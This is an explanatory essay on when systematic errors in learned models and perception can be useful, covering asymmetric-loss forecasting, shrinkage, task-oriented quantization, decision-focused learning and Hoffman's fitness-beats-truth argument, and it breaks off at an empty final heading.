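# Can systematic errors in learned models be useful?

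## What is a systematic error in a learned model, and what would make one useful?

A learned model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high score. Such models estimate distances from camera images, forecast the weather and predict the next word of a text. All of them make errors. Some errors scatter around the right answer and cancel out over many cases. Others, called systematic errors or distortions, are off in the same direction every time. Engineers usually treat a distortion as a defect and expect the system to improve once they remove it, which is often but not always the case.

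Suppose a car's distance estimator always reads a fifth too short. The car has to start braking 40 metres from an obstacle, where the estimator reads 32 metres. Engineers tuned the brake controller on the road with this estimator in place, so it brakes at a reading of 32. The car stops where it should even though every reading is wrong. If a mechanic then installs a perfect estimator without retuning the controller, the car will start braking 32 metres from the obstacle, which is 8 metres too late.

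The bias of an estimate $\hat{x}$ is $E[\hat{x}] - x$, where $x$ is the true value, here the real distance in metres, and $E[\hat{x}]$ is the average of many readings under the same conditions. Noise is how far a single reading is from that average. Readings of 39, 40 and 41 for an obstacle at 50 metres have a bias of −10 metres and noise of about 1 metre either way. Averaging more readings reduces the noise but not the bias. The conditions have to be the same because an estimator that reads short in fog and long in sunshine may have an average error of zero over a year and still have two systematic errors.

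The same terms apply to predictions. Many systems contain a world model, which predicts how the environment will change, often in response to the system's own actions. A world model for the car might predict its speed one second after the brakes engage. The true value is the speed the car actually reaches, and if the model always predicts a lower speed, it has a distortion.

### Omission, recoding and falsehood

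People often confuse three ways in which a model can differ from its subject. It can omit something, as a street map leaves out the trees. It can represent something in another form, as a logarithmic scale stores 10 metres as 1, 100 metres as 2 and 1,000 metres as 3. Only the third kind of difference makes a model false, as when a map shows a bridge where there is none.

On the logarithmic scale, the step from 10 to 20 metres is as large as the step from 100 to 200, but anyone who knows the rule can recover the distance exactly. An error arises only if another component reads the stored 2 as two metres. With a limited number of digits, the scale does lose detail, especially at long range. Omission can also lead to a false belief, depending on the reader, as when a sailor takes a blank patch of chart for open water.

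Some navigation software gives an example of selective omission. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained software agents to steer a simulated body through 3D replicas of real houses. The agents are "blind" in that they sense only their own movement. Each one receives the coordinates of a goal relative to its starting point and can step forward 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees or stop. It has no mapping module, only a general-purpose network that carries a memory from one step to the next. In unfamiliar houses, the agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes, on routes roughly 62.9% as efficient as the shortest path. Agents with no memory of earlier steps almost never reached it.

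Wijmans and colleagues tested what the memory held by copying it, at the end of a journey, into a second blind agent and sending that agent on the same journey. The second agent's efficiency was 85.0%, 13 points higher than that of one that started with a blank memory. Those 13 points are a fairer measure of what the memory's contents added than the full gap of 22. A separate network could also draw a rough floor plan from the memory. But the memory preserved detours poorly. A network trained to recover the agent's past positions did badly on stretches where the agent had looped away and come back. The second agent left these loops out of its own journey. Of 216 hand-labelled episodes, 62% had at least one loop, and the loops lasted 101 steps on average.

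The memory thus keeps what bears on the goal and drops much of the rest, which is an omission rather than a falsehood. Wijmans and colleagues think the forgetting partly explains the shortcuts. That is plausible, but they did not test it by restoring the forgotten detours to the memory and running the second agent again. The agent might have taken the same shortcuts with a fuller memory.

### Wrong about what?

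An estimator that prints "distance: 40 m" is easy to check for error because the label specifies what the number means. The activations inside a neural network, the thousands of numbers that pass from one layer to the next, have no such labels, so we have to establish what a pattern of activations represents before we can call it false.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts the ways researchers talk about representation into three levels. At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about, meaning anything it statistically depends on. This standard is too weak to count anything as an error. The car's reading of 40 always goes with a true distance of 50 metres, so it carries perfect information about the distance. The review describes a similar case, a person wearing prism glasses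 that flip the image. The wearer reaches left for an object on the right, yet the states of their visual system depend on the scene as strongly as anyone else's.

Level 2 adds that the information must be usable, meaning that it is relevant to some goal and in a format that a later stage could read. The goal sets a standard by which a response can be wrong. Suppose an area of the brain responds to an electrical outlet exactly as it does to a face. At Level 1, the area represents "face or outlet", so both responses are correct. But if the goal is to recognise people, its response to the outlet is a mistake. Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) holds that any theory of representation has to deal with it.

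At level 3, the system must use the state, so the state must causally affect what the system does. Researchers can check this by altering the state and watching the output. To show that a network uses a state *as* a distance, they must also show that the behaviour changes in a way that suits a different distance. An error at this level is a state that produces behaviour suited to a situation that does not exist, as when a robot hand closes on empty air. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes such an error in a network that almost implements a simple circuit for checking whether two inputs are the same. On one pair of different inputs, the network behaves as if they matched, and this misrepresentation helps explain why it outputs the wrong label.

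Philosophers disagree about whether the definition of representation should include the capacity for error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues for leaving it out but keeping conditions close to information and use.

Whether a reading counts as an error may depend on how it is used. The tuned controller responds to a reading of 32 exactly as a good driver responds to a distance of 40 metres. If a reading's use determines its meaning, then "32" means 40 metres in this car, so the reading is correct and there is no distortion. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether this argument works.

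### Reliable misrepresentation

The philosopher Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, uses "reliable misrepresentation" to mean getting things wrong in the same way every time. She borrows a distinction from statistics, where a test is reliable if it gives the same person about the same score each time, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A college entrance test can be reliable without being valid, and she thinks mental states can be too. Suppose that nothing really has the colours we see, and that surfaces merely reflect light in different proportions. Then seeing your car as red is a mistake, but because you make it every time, it still helps you find the car in a car park. If sweetness and bitterness are not really in food, tasting sugars one way and many poisons another still keeps people alive. She claims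 only that colour and taste could be like this, not that they are.

She targets tracking theories, which hold that a state represents whatever it tracks, by causation or correlation, under certain favoured conditions. In the version called teleosemantics, those are the conditions in which the state helped an organism's ancestors survive and reproduce. She argues that a state that reliably tracks some property Q, such as the way a surface reflects light, is useful because it is reliable, so natural selection favours it. But then, according to teleosemantics, the state represents Q and is accurate. Teleosemantics allows reliable error if the environment has changed since the ancestors' time, but selection in the new environment soon gives the state a new content, which removes the error. The theory therefore excludes a "clean case", meaning a state that is useful, stable over generations, robustly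 caused, and false.

She gives two main reasons for wanting to keep clean cases possible. The first is that reliable misrepresentation can explain both success and error. We experience a dictionary as heavy in itself, although we track a relation between the book and the Earth. If that experience is a reliable misrepresentation, it explains both why we are good at telling objects apart by lifting them and why we might wrongly expect the book to be hard to lift on the Moon. The second reason is that a tracking theory makes some questions far too easy to answer. One could conclude that redness exists from the facts that we see red and that seeing red is useful, without examining the surface of any object.

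Artiga (2014), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, replied that teleosemantics can account for most cases of regular error. Fine hairs on a cockroach's rear sense fast-moving air and trigger an escape. Most of these alarms are probably false, but they still mean "predator" because the occasional real predator explains why the mechanism evolved. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks smaller when large circles surround it, a by-product of a sense of size that is mostly accurate. A toad raised in a laboratory, snapping at pellets as if they were flies, can be wrong all its life. Artiga concedes that the theory cannot account for one case, in which selection favoured a state because of Q but the state represents something else. He denies that this is a problem because, in his view, saying that the theory excludes such a case only restates the theory.

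Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, accepted one correction, that every attribution of the property must be false, which excludes the cockroach. The term "systematic error" is broader and includes it, since its errors tend to be false alarms. She kept her main point, arguing that an obvious consequence of a theory can still be a bad one. Selection favours accuracy only so far as accuracy is useful. A creature might need to keep track of a complicated property and do it by representing a simpler one that nothing has, because the simpler one is easier to represent. She leaves whether any creature does this to empirical research.

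Mendelovici seems to have the stronger argument, and the example of the dictionary on the Moon suggests why. Even if a false content works in one routine, its falsity matters when it is used outside that routine. The car's controller compensates for distance readings that are too short, but a new component that divided the same readings by speed to calculate the time to a collision would get the wrong answer.

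The same point applies to networks, with training in place of evolution. *The Concept of Representation in ML* points out that language models did not evolve, so a theory based only on evolutionary history is hard to apply to them, but a state can acquire a function in other ways. If success in training settled what every internal state meant, any distortion that training had rewarded would count as accurate by definition, and no experiment could find a useful error. The practical remedy is to use a standard of accuracy that is defined independently of success, such as metres on the road, the labels in a dataset, or the true state of a simulator.

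### Correcting the error

Once the standard is fixed, a repair test can show whether a distortion is useful. Researchers replace the distorted quantity with the true one, leave the rest of the system unchanged, and measure performance again. The distortion was useful if performance gets worse, harmful if it gets better, and idle if it stays the same.

The same short-reading estimator can be useful, harmful or idle. It is useful in the car with the tuned controller, because repairing it makes the car brake late. It is harmful in a car whose engineers assumed the readings were accurate and set the trigger at 40 metres, because that car brakes at a true 50 metres, 10 metres early, and the repair fixes this. It is idle for a component that only picks the nearer of two obstacles, because reducing both distances by a fifth doesn't change their order.

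An error can be useful in this sense even if the system could do without it. The mechanic could have retuned the controller to trigger at 40, and the car would have stopped as well as before. Letting the other parts adapt after a correction is called refitting. Let $g(x)$ be the distorted reading of the true value $x$, and let $c$ be the rule that turns readings into actions, so that the original system does $c(g(x))$. After the repair, the controller receives $x$ itself. Refitting can then give it the new rule $c'(x) = c(g(x))$, which reproduces all the old actions. A downstream part that can learn any rule, and that finds the best one, therefore never performs worse with the true value than with the distorted reading.

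A distortion stays useful after refitting only if one of those conditions fails. The downstream part may be too simple to express the new rule, or may have too few examples to find it. Or the correction may have removed information that the reading carried about something besides $x$. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) split the error of a two-stage system along similar lines in *Fixes That Fail*. In one of their constructed examples, a better upstream model puts each point closer to its true position, but the two classes then need a curved boundary between them. The downstream classifier can draw only straight boundaries, so retraining it does not fix the problem.

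They also tested a real system that detects cars from a pair of camera images. An upstream model estimates disparity, the shift of each point between the two images, which the system uses to calculate depth. A new version of this model cut the average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21, but the car detector, retrained on the new estimates, fell from 39.91 to 38.75 in average precision (higher is better). With the true disparities it scored 68.06. Removing the old model's errors entirely would have helped a great deal, so those errors were not useful. The detector got worse because the new model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, and most cars were far away.

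One of the two pedestrian detectors got worse for a different reason. With the new estimates, its score fell from 34.42 to 27.64, even though the test counted only people within 20 metres, where those estimates were better. The detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new estimates raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20.

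## Why can a wrong estimate give a better result than a right one?

A wrong estimate can give a better result when a second error compensates for the first, as in the car with the tuned brakes. It can also help when mistakes in one direction do more harm than mistakes in the other, when the data are too noisy to trust fully, or when a system has too little room to record everything and its designers have to choose what it gets right.

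### Unequal costs

Suppose a fishmonger buys fish every morning at €9 a kilogram and sells it at €10. Fish left over in the evening is worthless. Daily demand follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 10 kilograms and a standard deviation of 1. A forecasting program prints a number each morning, and the fishmonger orders that much. The fishmonger loses €9 for each kilogram the program overestimates demand, and €1 of profit for each kilogram it underestimates demand.

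If the program prints 10, the fishmonger's average surplus is 0.399 kilograms, counting days without a surplus as zero, and the average shortage, counted the same way, is also 0.399 kilograms. The average cost is 9 × 0.399 + 1 × 0.399, or €3.99. If the program prints 8.72, the average surplus drops to 0.047 kilograms and the average shortage rises to 1.329, for an average cost of €1.755. But the forecast is less accurate, because its root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, rises from 1 to $\sqrt{1 + 1.28^2}$, or about 1.6.

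To see where 8.72 comes from, consider what one extra gram does to an order of $r$ kilograms. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that demand is at most $r$. The extra gram goes unsold with probability $F(r)$, which loses money at €9 a kilogram, and sells with probability $1 - F(r)$, which earns €1 a kilogram. Adding fish pays until the two balance:

$$9F(r) = 1 - F(r), \quad \text{so} \quad F(r) = \tfrac{1}{10}.$$

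The best number is therefore the 10th percentile, the level that demand falls below on one day in ten. In a normal distribution this is 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. In general, if the loss per unit is $a$ for underestimating and $b$ for overestimating, the best report $r^*$ satisfies $F(r^*) = a/(a+b)$. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) derives this rule, and *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) traces it back to Koenker and Bassett in 1978. The rule is useful in electricity grids with a lot of renewable power, where traders have to choose bids and operators have to choose reserves.

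Adding back the missing 1.28 kilograms would cost the fishmonger about €2.23 a day, so this bias is a useful distortion. But that correction removes only the bias and leaves the noise. A program that foresaw each day's demand exactly would bring the cost down to zero. The bias pays only because demand is uncertain, and the best amount of it depends on how uncertain. As Christoffersen and Diebold show, the best report under a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is

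$$r^* = \mu + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{a}{a+b}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean. On a quiet day with a standard deviation of 0.25, the best forecast is 9.68, which costs €0.44. A program that went on subtracting 1.28 would cost €1.28 that day, which is worse than the €1.00 for simply reporting the mean.

Whether 8.72 is an error is debatable, because it is right as a forecast of the 10th percentile of demand but wrong as a forecast of the average. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that comparing forecasters can be meaningless if they are asked for "a forecast" without being told which of these to report. He simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" who knew how the prices arose always reported the true mean for the day, and a "pessimist" always said 0.05.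 The pessimist had no skill but had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. This happened only because the statistician reported the mean, while the median minimises absolute error. The prices were skewed, with many small values and a few very large ones, so the median was less than half the mean. A forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who reported the median scored 0.86.

### Shrinkage

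A bias can also make an estimate more accurate. For example, if an instrument measures a quantity whose true value is 1, and its readings are right on average but have a variance of 4, their mean squared error is 4. Multiplying every reading by 0.2 brings the average down to 0.2, a bias of −0.8, but reduces the variance to 0.2² × 4 = 0.16. Mean squared error is squared bias plus variance, so it falls to 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, a fifth of the original.

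For a true value $\theta$, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and factor $k$, the error is

$$(1-k)^2\theta^2 + k^2\sigma^2,$$

which is smallest at $k = \theta^2/(\theta^2+\sigma^2)$. With these numbers that is 1/5. The fishmonger accepted a less accurate forecast to save money, whereas here the biased estimate is the more accurate one, and no asymmetry in the costs is needed to justify it.

But the best factor depends on the true value, which the instrument is supposed to measure. If the true value were 5, the factor of 0.2 would give a mean squared error of 16.16, about four times that of the raw readings. This factor reduces the error only for true values between about −2.45 and 2.45, so shrinking a single reading relies on the true value being near zero.

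With three or more quantities, the bet becomes unnecessary. In 1961, James and Stein presented an estimator that has a lower expected total squared error than the raw readings whatever the true values are. In its simplest form it multiplies $p$ readings by

$$1 - \frac{(p-2)\sigma^2}{\lVert X\rVert^2},$$

where $\lVert X\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared readings. The readings themselves thus set the factor. Large readings barely shrink and small ones shrink a lot. The quantities don't even have to be related to each other. The guarantee covers only the total, however, and the estimate of any one quantity may get worse.

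In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris used estimators of this kind to predict baseball players' batting averages. Early in a season, the player with the highest average is probably both good and lucky, so moving his average towards the group's usually improves the prediction. However, this will underestimate a player who really is exceptional.

### Limited capacity

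A float in a tank measures the water level, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 centimetres. It can send only one bit, a yes or a no, to a control room where an operator must run a pump whenever the level is above 90 centimetres. The operator takes each signal to mean the middle of the range it stands for.

To make the reading as accurate as possible, an engineer would split the range at 50. The operator then reads either 25 or 75, with a mean squared error of 208 (50²/12). But this split doesn't help the operator decide when to run the pump, because only a fifth of the levels above 50 are also above 90. The operator makes the fewest mistakes by never running it, and is still wrong 10% of the time. If the engineer splits the range at 90 instead, the operator reads either 45 or 95. The mean squared error almost triples to 608, but every pumping decision is right.

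With the second code, a true level of 10 always reads as 45. Telling the operator the true level would not change any decision, so this error neither helps nor harms. The benefit comes from the position of the boundary, and with only one bit, putting it there requires accepting a larger error. A logarithmic code divides a limited capacity in another way, with finer steps at small values.

Engineers have studied this choice mostly for communication. *Hardware-Limited Task-Based Quantization* (2018) compares two ways to obtain a quantity from a signal. The first records the signal as faithfully as possible and estimates the quantity from the recording. The second designs the recording around the quantity. The best design estimates the quantity first and then uses all the bits to record the estimate. Designing around the task can improve learned systems considerably. In *Goal-Oriented Ordered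 Autoencoding for Successive Refinement in Progressive Communication* (2026), a classifier labelled 77.5% of the original images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 4.7% on images compressed to keep reconstruction error low, and to 55.4% when training for the compression also took the classification task into account. A code trained end to end for classification reached 72.9% with 225 bits per image, about a thousandth of the original size.

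Storing a close approximation of the best action is only sometimes a good way to design around the task. According to *Task-Oriented Quantization for Quadratic Scheduling* (2026), it works when the best action lies well inside the permitted range. The cost curve is flat around its lowest point, so small errors there raise the cost very little. But if a constraint stops the action before it reaches that point, the curve may still be steep, and even a small error that crosses the boundary can raise the cost a lot.

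### Errors that cancel

Suppose a sensor with a gain of 0.8 feeds an amplifier with a gain of 1.25, when both gains should be 1. The sensor turns a true value of 50 into 40, and the amplifier turns it back into 50. Repairing only the sensor raises the output to 62.5, repairing only the amplifier lowers it to 40, and repairing both leaves it at 50. Each error is useful while the other remains, but having both is no better than having neither. Testing a repair to a single component can therefore make its error look valuable when it only compensates for the other component's error.

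Retuning the amplifier after repairing the sensor would solve the problem, as retuning did for the car's brakes. Wu and colleagues constructed an example in which retraining is not enough. Two classifiers make errors in opposite places, and a third model makes perfect predictions from their yes-or-no answers alone. Replacing one classifier with a version that makes no errors on its own task makes the third model worse, even after retraining, because the old errors contained information about the input that the correct answers don't.

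Wu and colleagues concede that the example looks contrived, but they expect similar patterns when two models predict outcomes that depend on each other. An online shop might use one model to predict whether a user will click on an advertisement and another to predict whether the user will buy the product. A user must click before buying, so the two models' errors are likely to be related.

### When the decision-maker can make the correction

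The fishmonger needs a biased forecast only because he orders whatever the program prints. If the program instead gave him the whole distribution, normal with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, he could work out that he should order 8.72 kilograms. His cost would be the same €1.755, and the forecast would be unbiased.

This holds for any decision with uncertain consequences. Statisticians call the action with the lowest expected loss under a given distribution the Bayes act. If the distribution is right, a distorted report cannot lead the decision-maker to an action with a lower expected loss. So a person who has the true distribution and unlimited time to calculate cannot gain, on average, from being misled.

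The decision-maker often needs much less than the full distribution. In *Minimizing the expected value of the asymmetric loss*, Yamaguchi, Yamaguchi and Nishii (2019) calculate a constant to add to a prediction to minimise the expected cost. They need only the costs and the distribution of the prediction's errors, so the method also works for a black-box model. In the fishmonger's case, the program prints its unadjusted estimate of 10, and he subtracts a safety margin of 1.28.

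Keeping the margin separate from the forecast also protects other users. Suppose a caterer relies on the same forecast but loses €9 for every missing kilogram and €1 for every spare one. Using the fishmonger's figure of 8.72 kg, the caterer would lose an average of €12.01 a day. Using the unadjusted forecast of 10 kg would reduce the average loss to €3.99, and adding a margin of 1.28 kg would reduce it to €1.755.

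The other mechanisms have the same limitation. If the true values of the measured quantity are normally distributed around zero with a variance of 1, the best estimate from a reading $X$ with noise variance 4 is $0.2X$. A recipient who knows this can take the raw reading and shrink it. The pump operator would not need the split at 90 if the float could transmit the exact level. A distortion is useful only if some part of the system is limited or fixed, and arguments that evolution favours false perception can be checked for the same condition.

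Such limits are common, though. In *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial on training predictions for decisions, Liu (2026) notes that estimating a full distribution and optimising over it can take too much computation. In the fishmonger's problem, which operations researchers call the newsvendor problem, the quantile offers a shortcut. Liu describes it as a "decision-corrected point prediction". With several products there may be no such shortcut, and Liu cites counterexamples in which no single forecast of demand, biased or unbiased, leads to the best orders.

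### Training predictions for decisions

If a model has to be wrong somewhere, its designers can try to put the errors where they do the least damage. Decision-focused learning does this by training a model on the quality of the decisions that follow from its predictions. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, developed a widely used version for problems such as choosing the shortest route. Let $c$ be the list of true costs, $\hat{c}$ the predicted costs, and $w^*(\hat{c})$ the choice that would be best if the predictions were true. Their measure of error is the decision regret,

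$$\ell(\hat{c}, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat{c}) - c^\top w^*(c),$$

the true cost of the choice made minus the true cost of the best choice.

Suppose two roads take 10 and 12 minutes. A model that predicts 30 and 31 minutes is far off, but the driver still takes the first road, so the regret is zero. A model that predicts 11.5 and 11 is much closer to the truth, but the driver takes the second road, and the regret is 2 minutes.

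Regret is awkward to train on because the usual training methods make many small adjustments to a model and keep those that reduce the error. A small change in the predicted times usually leaves the choice of road, and therefore the regret, unchanged. When the choice does flip, the regret jumps. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a smoother substitute, called SPO+, that is never lower than the regret. For the two roads, SPO+ is zero if the model predicts that the first road is at least 1 minute faster, which is half the true difference. It rises by 2 for each minute the prediction falls short of that. When the prediction falls short, small adjustments can therefore reduce SPO+, which also pushes the model to leave some margin between the two roads.

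In an example with 20 data points, the costs of two routes follow curves that depend on a single feature, such as the weather, but the model has to predict each cost with a straight line. Least squares produces lines that follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the model picks the wrong route over a whole range of conditions. The lines trained on regret look nothing like the data, yet they choose correctly for all 20 points. Any two lines would do the same if they crossed between 0.8 and 0.9 on the feature's scale and the line for the costlier route was higher on each side of the crossing.

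The straight line in this example corresponds to the single bit in the water tank. It has only two adjustable numbers, and least squares sets them to fit all the data, including the data where one route is obviously better. Liu also concludes that, when collecting data, observations near the point where the best choice changes are much more useful than observations far from it, although the distant ones may improve accuracy more.

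Elmachtoub and Grigas write that their method, SPO+, makes "'better' wrong predictions" that lead the optimiser to near-optimal solutions. In their shortest-path experiments, its advantage generally grew as the model's assumptions became less accurate. When the true relationship was highly nonlinear, a linear model trained with SPO+ beat a random forest, a much more flexible method that combines many decision trees.

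The strange-looking lines give better results than the most accurate straight lines, but not better than the true average costs. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, when costs add up in this way, predicting the true averages minimises expected regret, provided that those averages have a single best choice. The benefit of the strange-looking lines comes from where they cross, and most of their error does not contribute to it.

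*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compares training for decisions with the traditional approach of fitting a probability distribution to the data by maximum likelihood and then optimising. It covers problems with nonlinear costs, including the newsvendor problem. Training for decisions makes large regrets less likely when the family of distributions is far enough from the truth, but the traditional approach can be safer when the family is nearly right. Liu's explanation is that turning predictions into decisions throws away information, which helps a model that cannot fit everything but slows learning in a model that could have learned the whole truth.

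*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) points out that real models are almost never exactly right, so what matters in practice is how wrong they are. This favours training for decisions when the model is crude and data are plentiful. With a good model and little data, training for ordinary accuracy is probably better.

Training a model for decisions does not always make its predictions inaccurate. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) shows that the direction in which training should move a model to reduce regret is the direction that reduces squared error, minus the parts that don't affect the decision. PEAR, a method built on this result, kept its predictions accurate in problems where good decisions depended closely on accuracy. In a knapsack problem, where the task is to pick the most valuable items that fit within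 a weight limit, the ranking of the items matters more than their exact values, and PEAR traded some accuracy for better choices.

The argument that the truth can't hurt assumes a single decision-maker, and it can fail when there are several. If one farmer loses the harvest in wet years and another in dry years, both would gladly agree before the season to share whatever they grow. But if a perfect weather forecast comes out before they sign, the farmer it favours will refuse, and both lose their insurance. In *Strategic Decision Focused Learning*, Handina, Diao and colleagues (2026) study games in which some players see a prediction before they act, such as a ranger who uses predicted wildlife locations to plan patrols against poachers. The prediction changes what the ranger does and how the poachers respond, but not where the animals are. The researchers prove that a more accurate prediction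 can leave the players who use it worse off, even if everyone calculates perfectly.

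## Does selection for success favour false perception?

Natural selection resembles decision-focused training in that accurate perception helps an animal leave descendants only if it improves what the animal does. Many vision scientists assume that it usually does, and conclude that evolution has made human perception largely accurate. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue instead that animals that perceive the world as it is lose out to animals that perceive only what matters for survival and reproduction.

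### The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem

*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, states the argument mathematically. The world has a set of possible states, $W$, such as the amounts of food a territory might hold. An animal has a set of sensory states, $X$, such as four colours. A sensory map assigns each world state a sensory state or, if the senses are noisy, a probability for each sensory state. A payoff function $f(w)$ gives the benefit of world state $w$ to the animal's fitness, meaning its reproductive success. The animal senses several territories and picks one.

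Two strategies compete. Both have the payoff function, the sensory map and the frequency of each world state, and both use Bayes' rule to work out the probability $P(w \mid x)$ of each world state given a sensory state $x$. The "truth" strategy keeps only the most probable world state for each sensory state, and picks the territory where that state has the highest payoff. The "fitness-only" strategy averages the payoffs over all the world states,

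$$F(x) = \sum_w f(w)\,P(w \mid x),$$

and picks the territory with the highest average.

In the paper's own example, an animal chooses between two foods by a sensation, here called a smell. There are three kinds of food:

| Food | How common | Payoff | Chance of smell 1 | Chance of smell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| B | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

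By Bayes' rule, smell 1 comes from A, B or C with probabilities 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13, and smell 2 with probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. The truth strategy therefore identifies smell 1 as B, worth 4, and smell 2 as C, worth 3, and chooses smell 1. But the average payoff is (20 + 36 + 9)/13 = 5 for smell 1 and (20 + 4 + 9)/5 = 6.6 for smell 2, so the fitness-only strategy does better by choosing smell 2.

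The theorem puts the strategies into a game in which pairs of animals take turns choosing territories and then reproduce in proportion to their payoffs. Part of the result follows from the definitions. The fitness-only strategy's first choice has the highest average payoff, so the truth strategy's first choice can at best equal it. Prakash and colleagues then estimate how often the truth strategy does worse. Over all possible payoff functions and frequencies of world states, they conclude, the fitness-only strategy drives it to extinction with a probability of at least

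$$\frac{|X|-3}{|X|-1},$$

where $|X|$ is the number of sensory states. This is one half for five sensory states and 98% for a hundred. For three or fewer, including the two smells in the example, the formula guarantees nothing.

The formula is less well supported than the inequality behind it. Fitness-only can fail to dominate only when both strategies prefer the same territory. With $n$ sensory states, Prakash and colleagues put the chance of this at $n$ coincidences out of $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of territories. But those pairs each contain two different territories, so they exclude the cases where the strategies choose the same one. With two sensory states, the calculated chance is 2, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The calculation also treats all combinations of choices as equally likely, although strategies that share their payoffs and probabilities will often agree. It also ignores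 the size of the loss. If payoffs change smoothly with temperature and each sensory state covers a thousandth of a degree, the best guess of the temperature is almost exactly right and both strategies earn nearly the same.

### Why the truth strategy loses

The truth strategy's guesses are the most probable ones. It loses because it treats them as certain and so ignores the one-in-five chance that smell 2 comes from the food worth 20. An animal that weights the payoffs by all its probabilities will choose smell 2, as the fitness-only strategy does. This choice is the Bayes act, the best action given accurate probabilities. Hoffman and Singh (2012) had already reinterpreted Bayesian decision theory as a way to evaluate expected fitness rather than to estimate the truth.

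Suppose the animal could see which food lay behind each smell. If the two foods vary independently, its average payoff would be 8.05, higher than with either strategy. The example therefore shows that reducing beliefs to a single guess lowers the animal's payoff, and that the animal would do better if it knew the truth.

Computing the expected payoff takes the same knowledge of the world as finding the most probable state. But evolution could build in a preference for smell 2, and the animal would then need neither the computation nor any beliefs about foods. This works as long as the payoffs stay the same. If food A became worthless, smell 1 would be worth 3.46 and smell 2 only 2.6, so the built-in preference would be wrong. An animal that knew how probable each food was given each smell would need to learn only the new value of A.

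The theorem also gives both strategies the same sensory map. It compares two ways of using a sensation, so it cannot show that selection distorts the sensations themselves. The published version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), makes the result conditional on the assumption that perception infers the state of the objective world. Hoffman's group rejects that assumption and offers the theorem as support for a different account of perception.

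### Perception as an interface

The interface theory of perception compares what we see to a computer desktop. Two files in the same folder may be stored far apart on the drive, and the folder is useful partly because it hides this. According to the theory, space and time are the desktop and physical objects are icons. In this view, an objective world exists, but shape, position and colour are the wrong terms for describing it.

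The theory's supporters take this literally. In *Probing the interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015) write that neurons have no causal powers and that no physical object has a definite position when nobody observes it. They cite quantum experiments to support the claim about position. Those experiments are compatible with the claim but don't establish it, since Bohm's version of quantum mechanics fits the same results and gives particles definite positions at all times.

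The evolutionary case for the theory depends on payoffs that are highest at intermediate values. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. Suppose the frog can see only a few colours. If the colours follow the amount of salt, two pools of different colours may be equally good for eggs. If they follow the payoff, very fresh and very salty pools share one colour and ideal pools have another, so the frog can choose by colour alone. In simulations by Hoffman's group, payoff-based perception regularly drove order-preserving perception to extinction.

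This is the same mechanism as in the water tank's one-bit float, and it depends on the frog having few colours and one decision to make. It is also doubtful that the frog's perception is false. A colour that means "bad for eggs" is correct for both the fresh pool and the salty one, though it doesn't distinguish them. It would be false only if another part of the frog used it as a measure of salt. Hoffman's group calls it non-veridical because their standard requires perception to preserve the structure of the world, in this case the order from less salt to more.

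### Is the opponent a straw man?

In the Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, the psychologist John Hummel objects that he knows of no perceptual scientist who thinks perception copies the world exactly. He also thinks the contests are rigged. In one of them, the "veridical" animal sees a resource that ranges from 0 to 100 in four equal bands of colour, and the payoff peaks at 50, on the border between two bands. The animal therefore cannot tell the best amounts from much worse ones. Moving the bands half a width to the right would solve this by centring one of them on the peak.

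Singh and Prakash, in *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, reply that they tested every definition of veridical perception, including weak ones, and that prominent researchers do describe perception as veridical. They say that moving the bands proves their point, because it improves the fit to payoffs by making the colours a worse guide to the quantity. The colours do become a worse guide. If all quantities are equally likely, the mean squared error of the best estimate rises from 52 to 72. But the bands still run in order from less to more, and Hoffman and his co-authors accept order-preserving perception as veridical. By that standard, Hummel's animal perceives the world truly and also finds the best territories. The reply works only if "veridical" has the much stronger meaning "as accurate as four colours allow".

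Hummel also objects that if the theory were true, nobody could know it, since every ruler and clock would belong to the interface too. A related worry is that the theory of evolution relies on observations of organisms and their environments. Hoffman's group answers that the argument requires only the abstract process of variation, selection and retention, which could operate in any world. This answer defends the theorem but not the claim that real payoffs tend to peak in the middle, because the evidence for that claim comes from measurements, for example of how much oxygen people need.

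### Counting payoff functions
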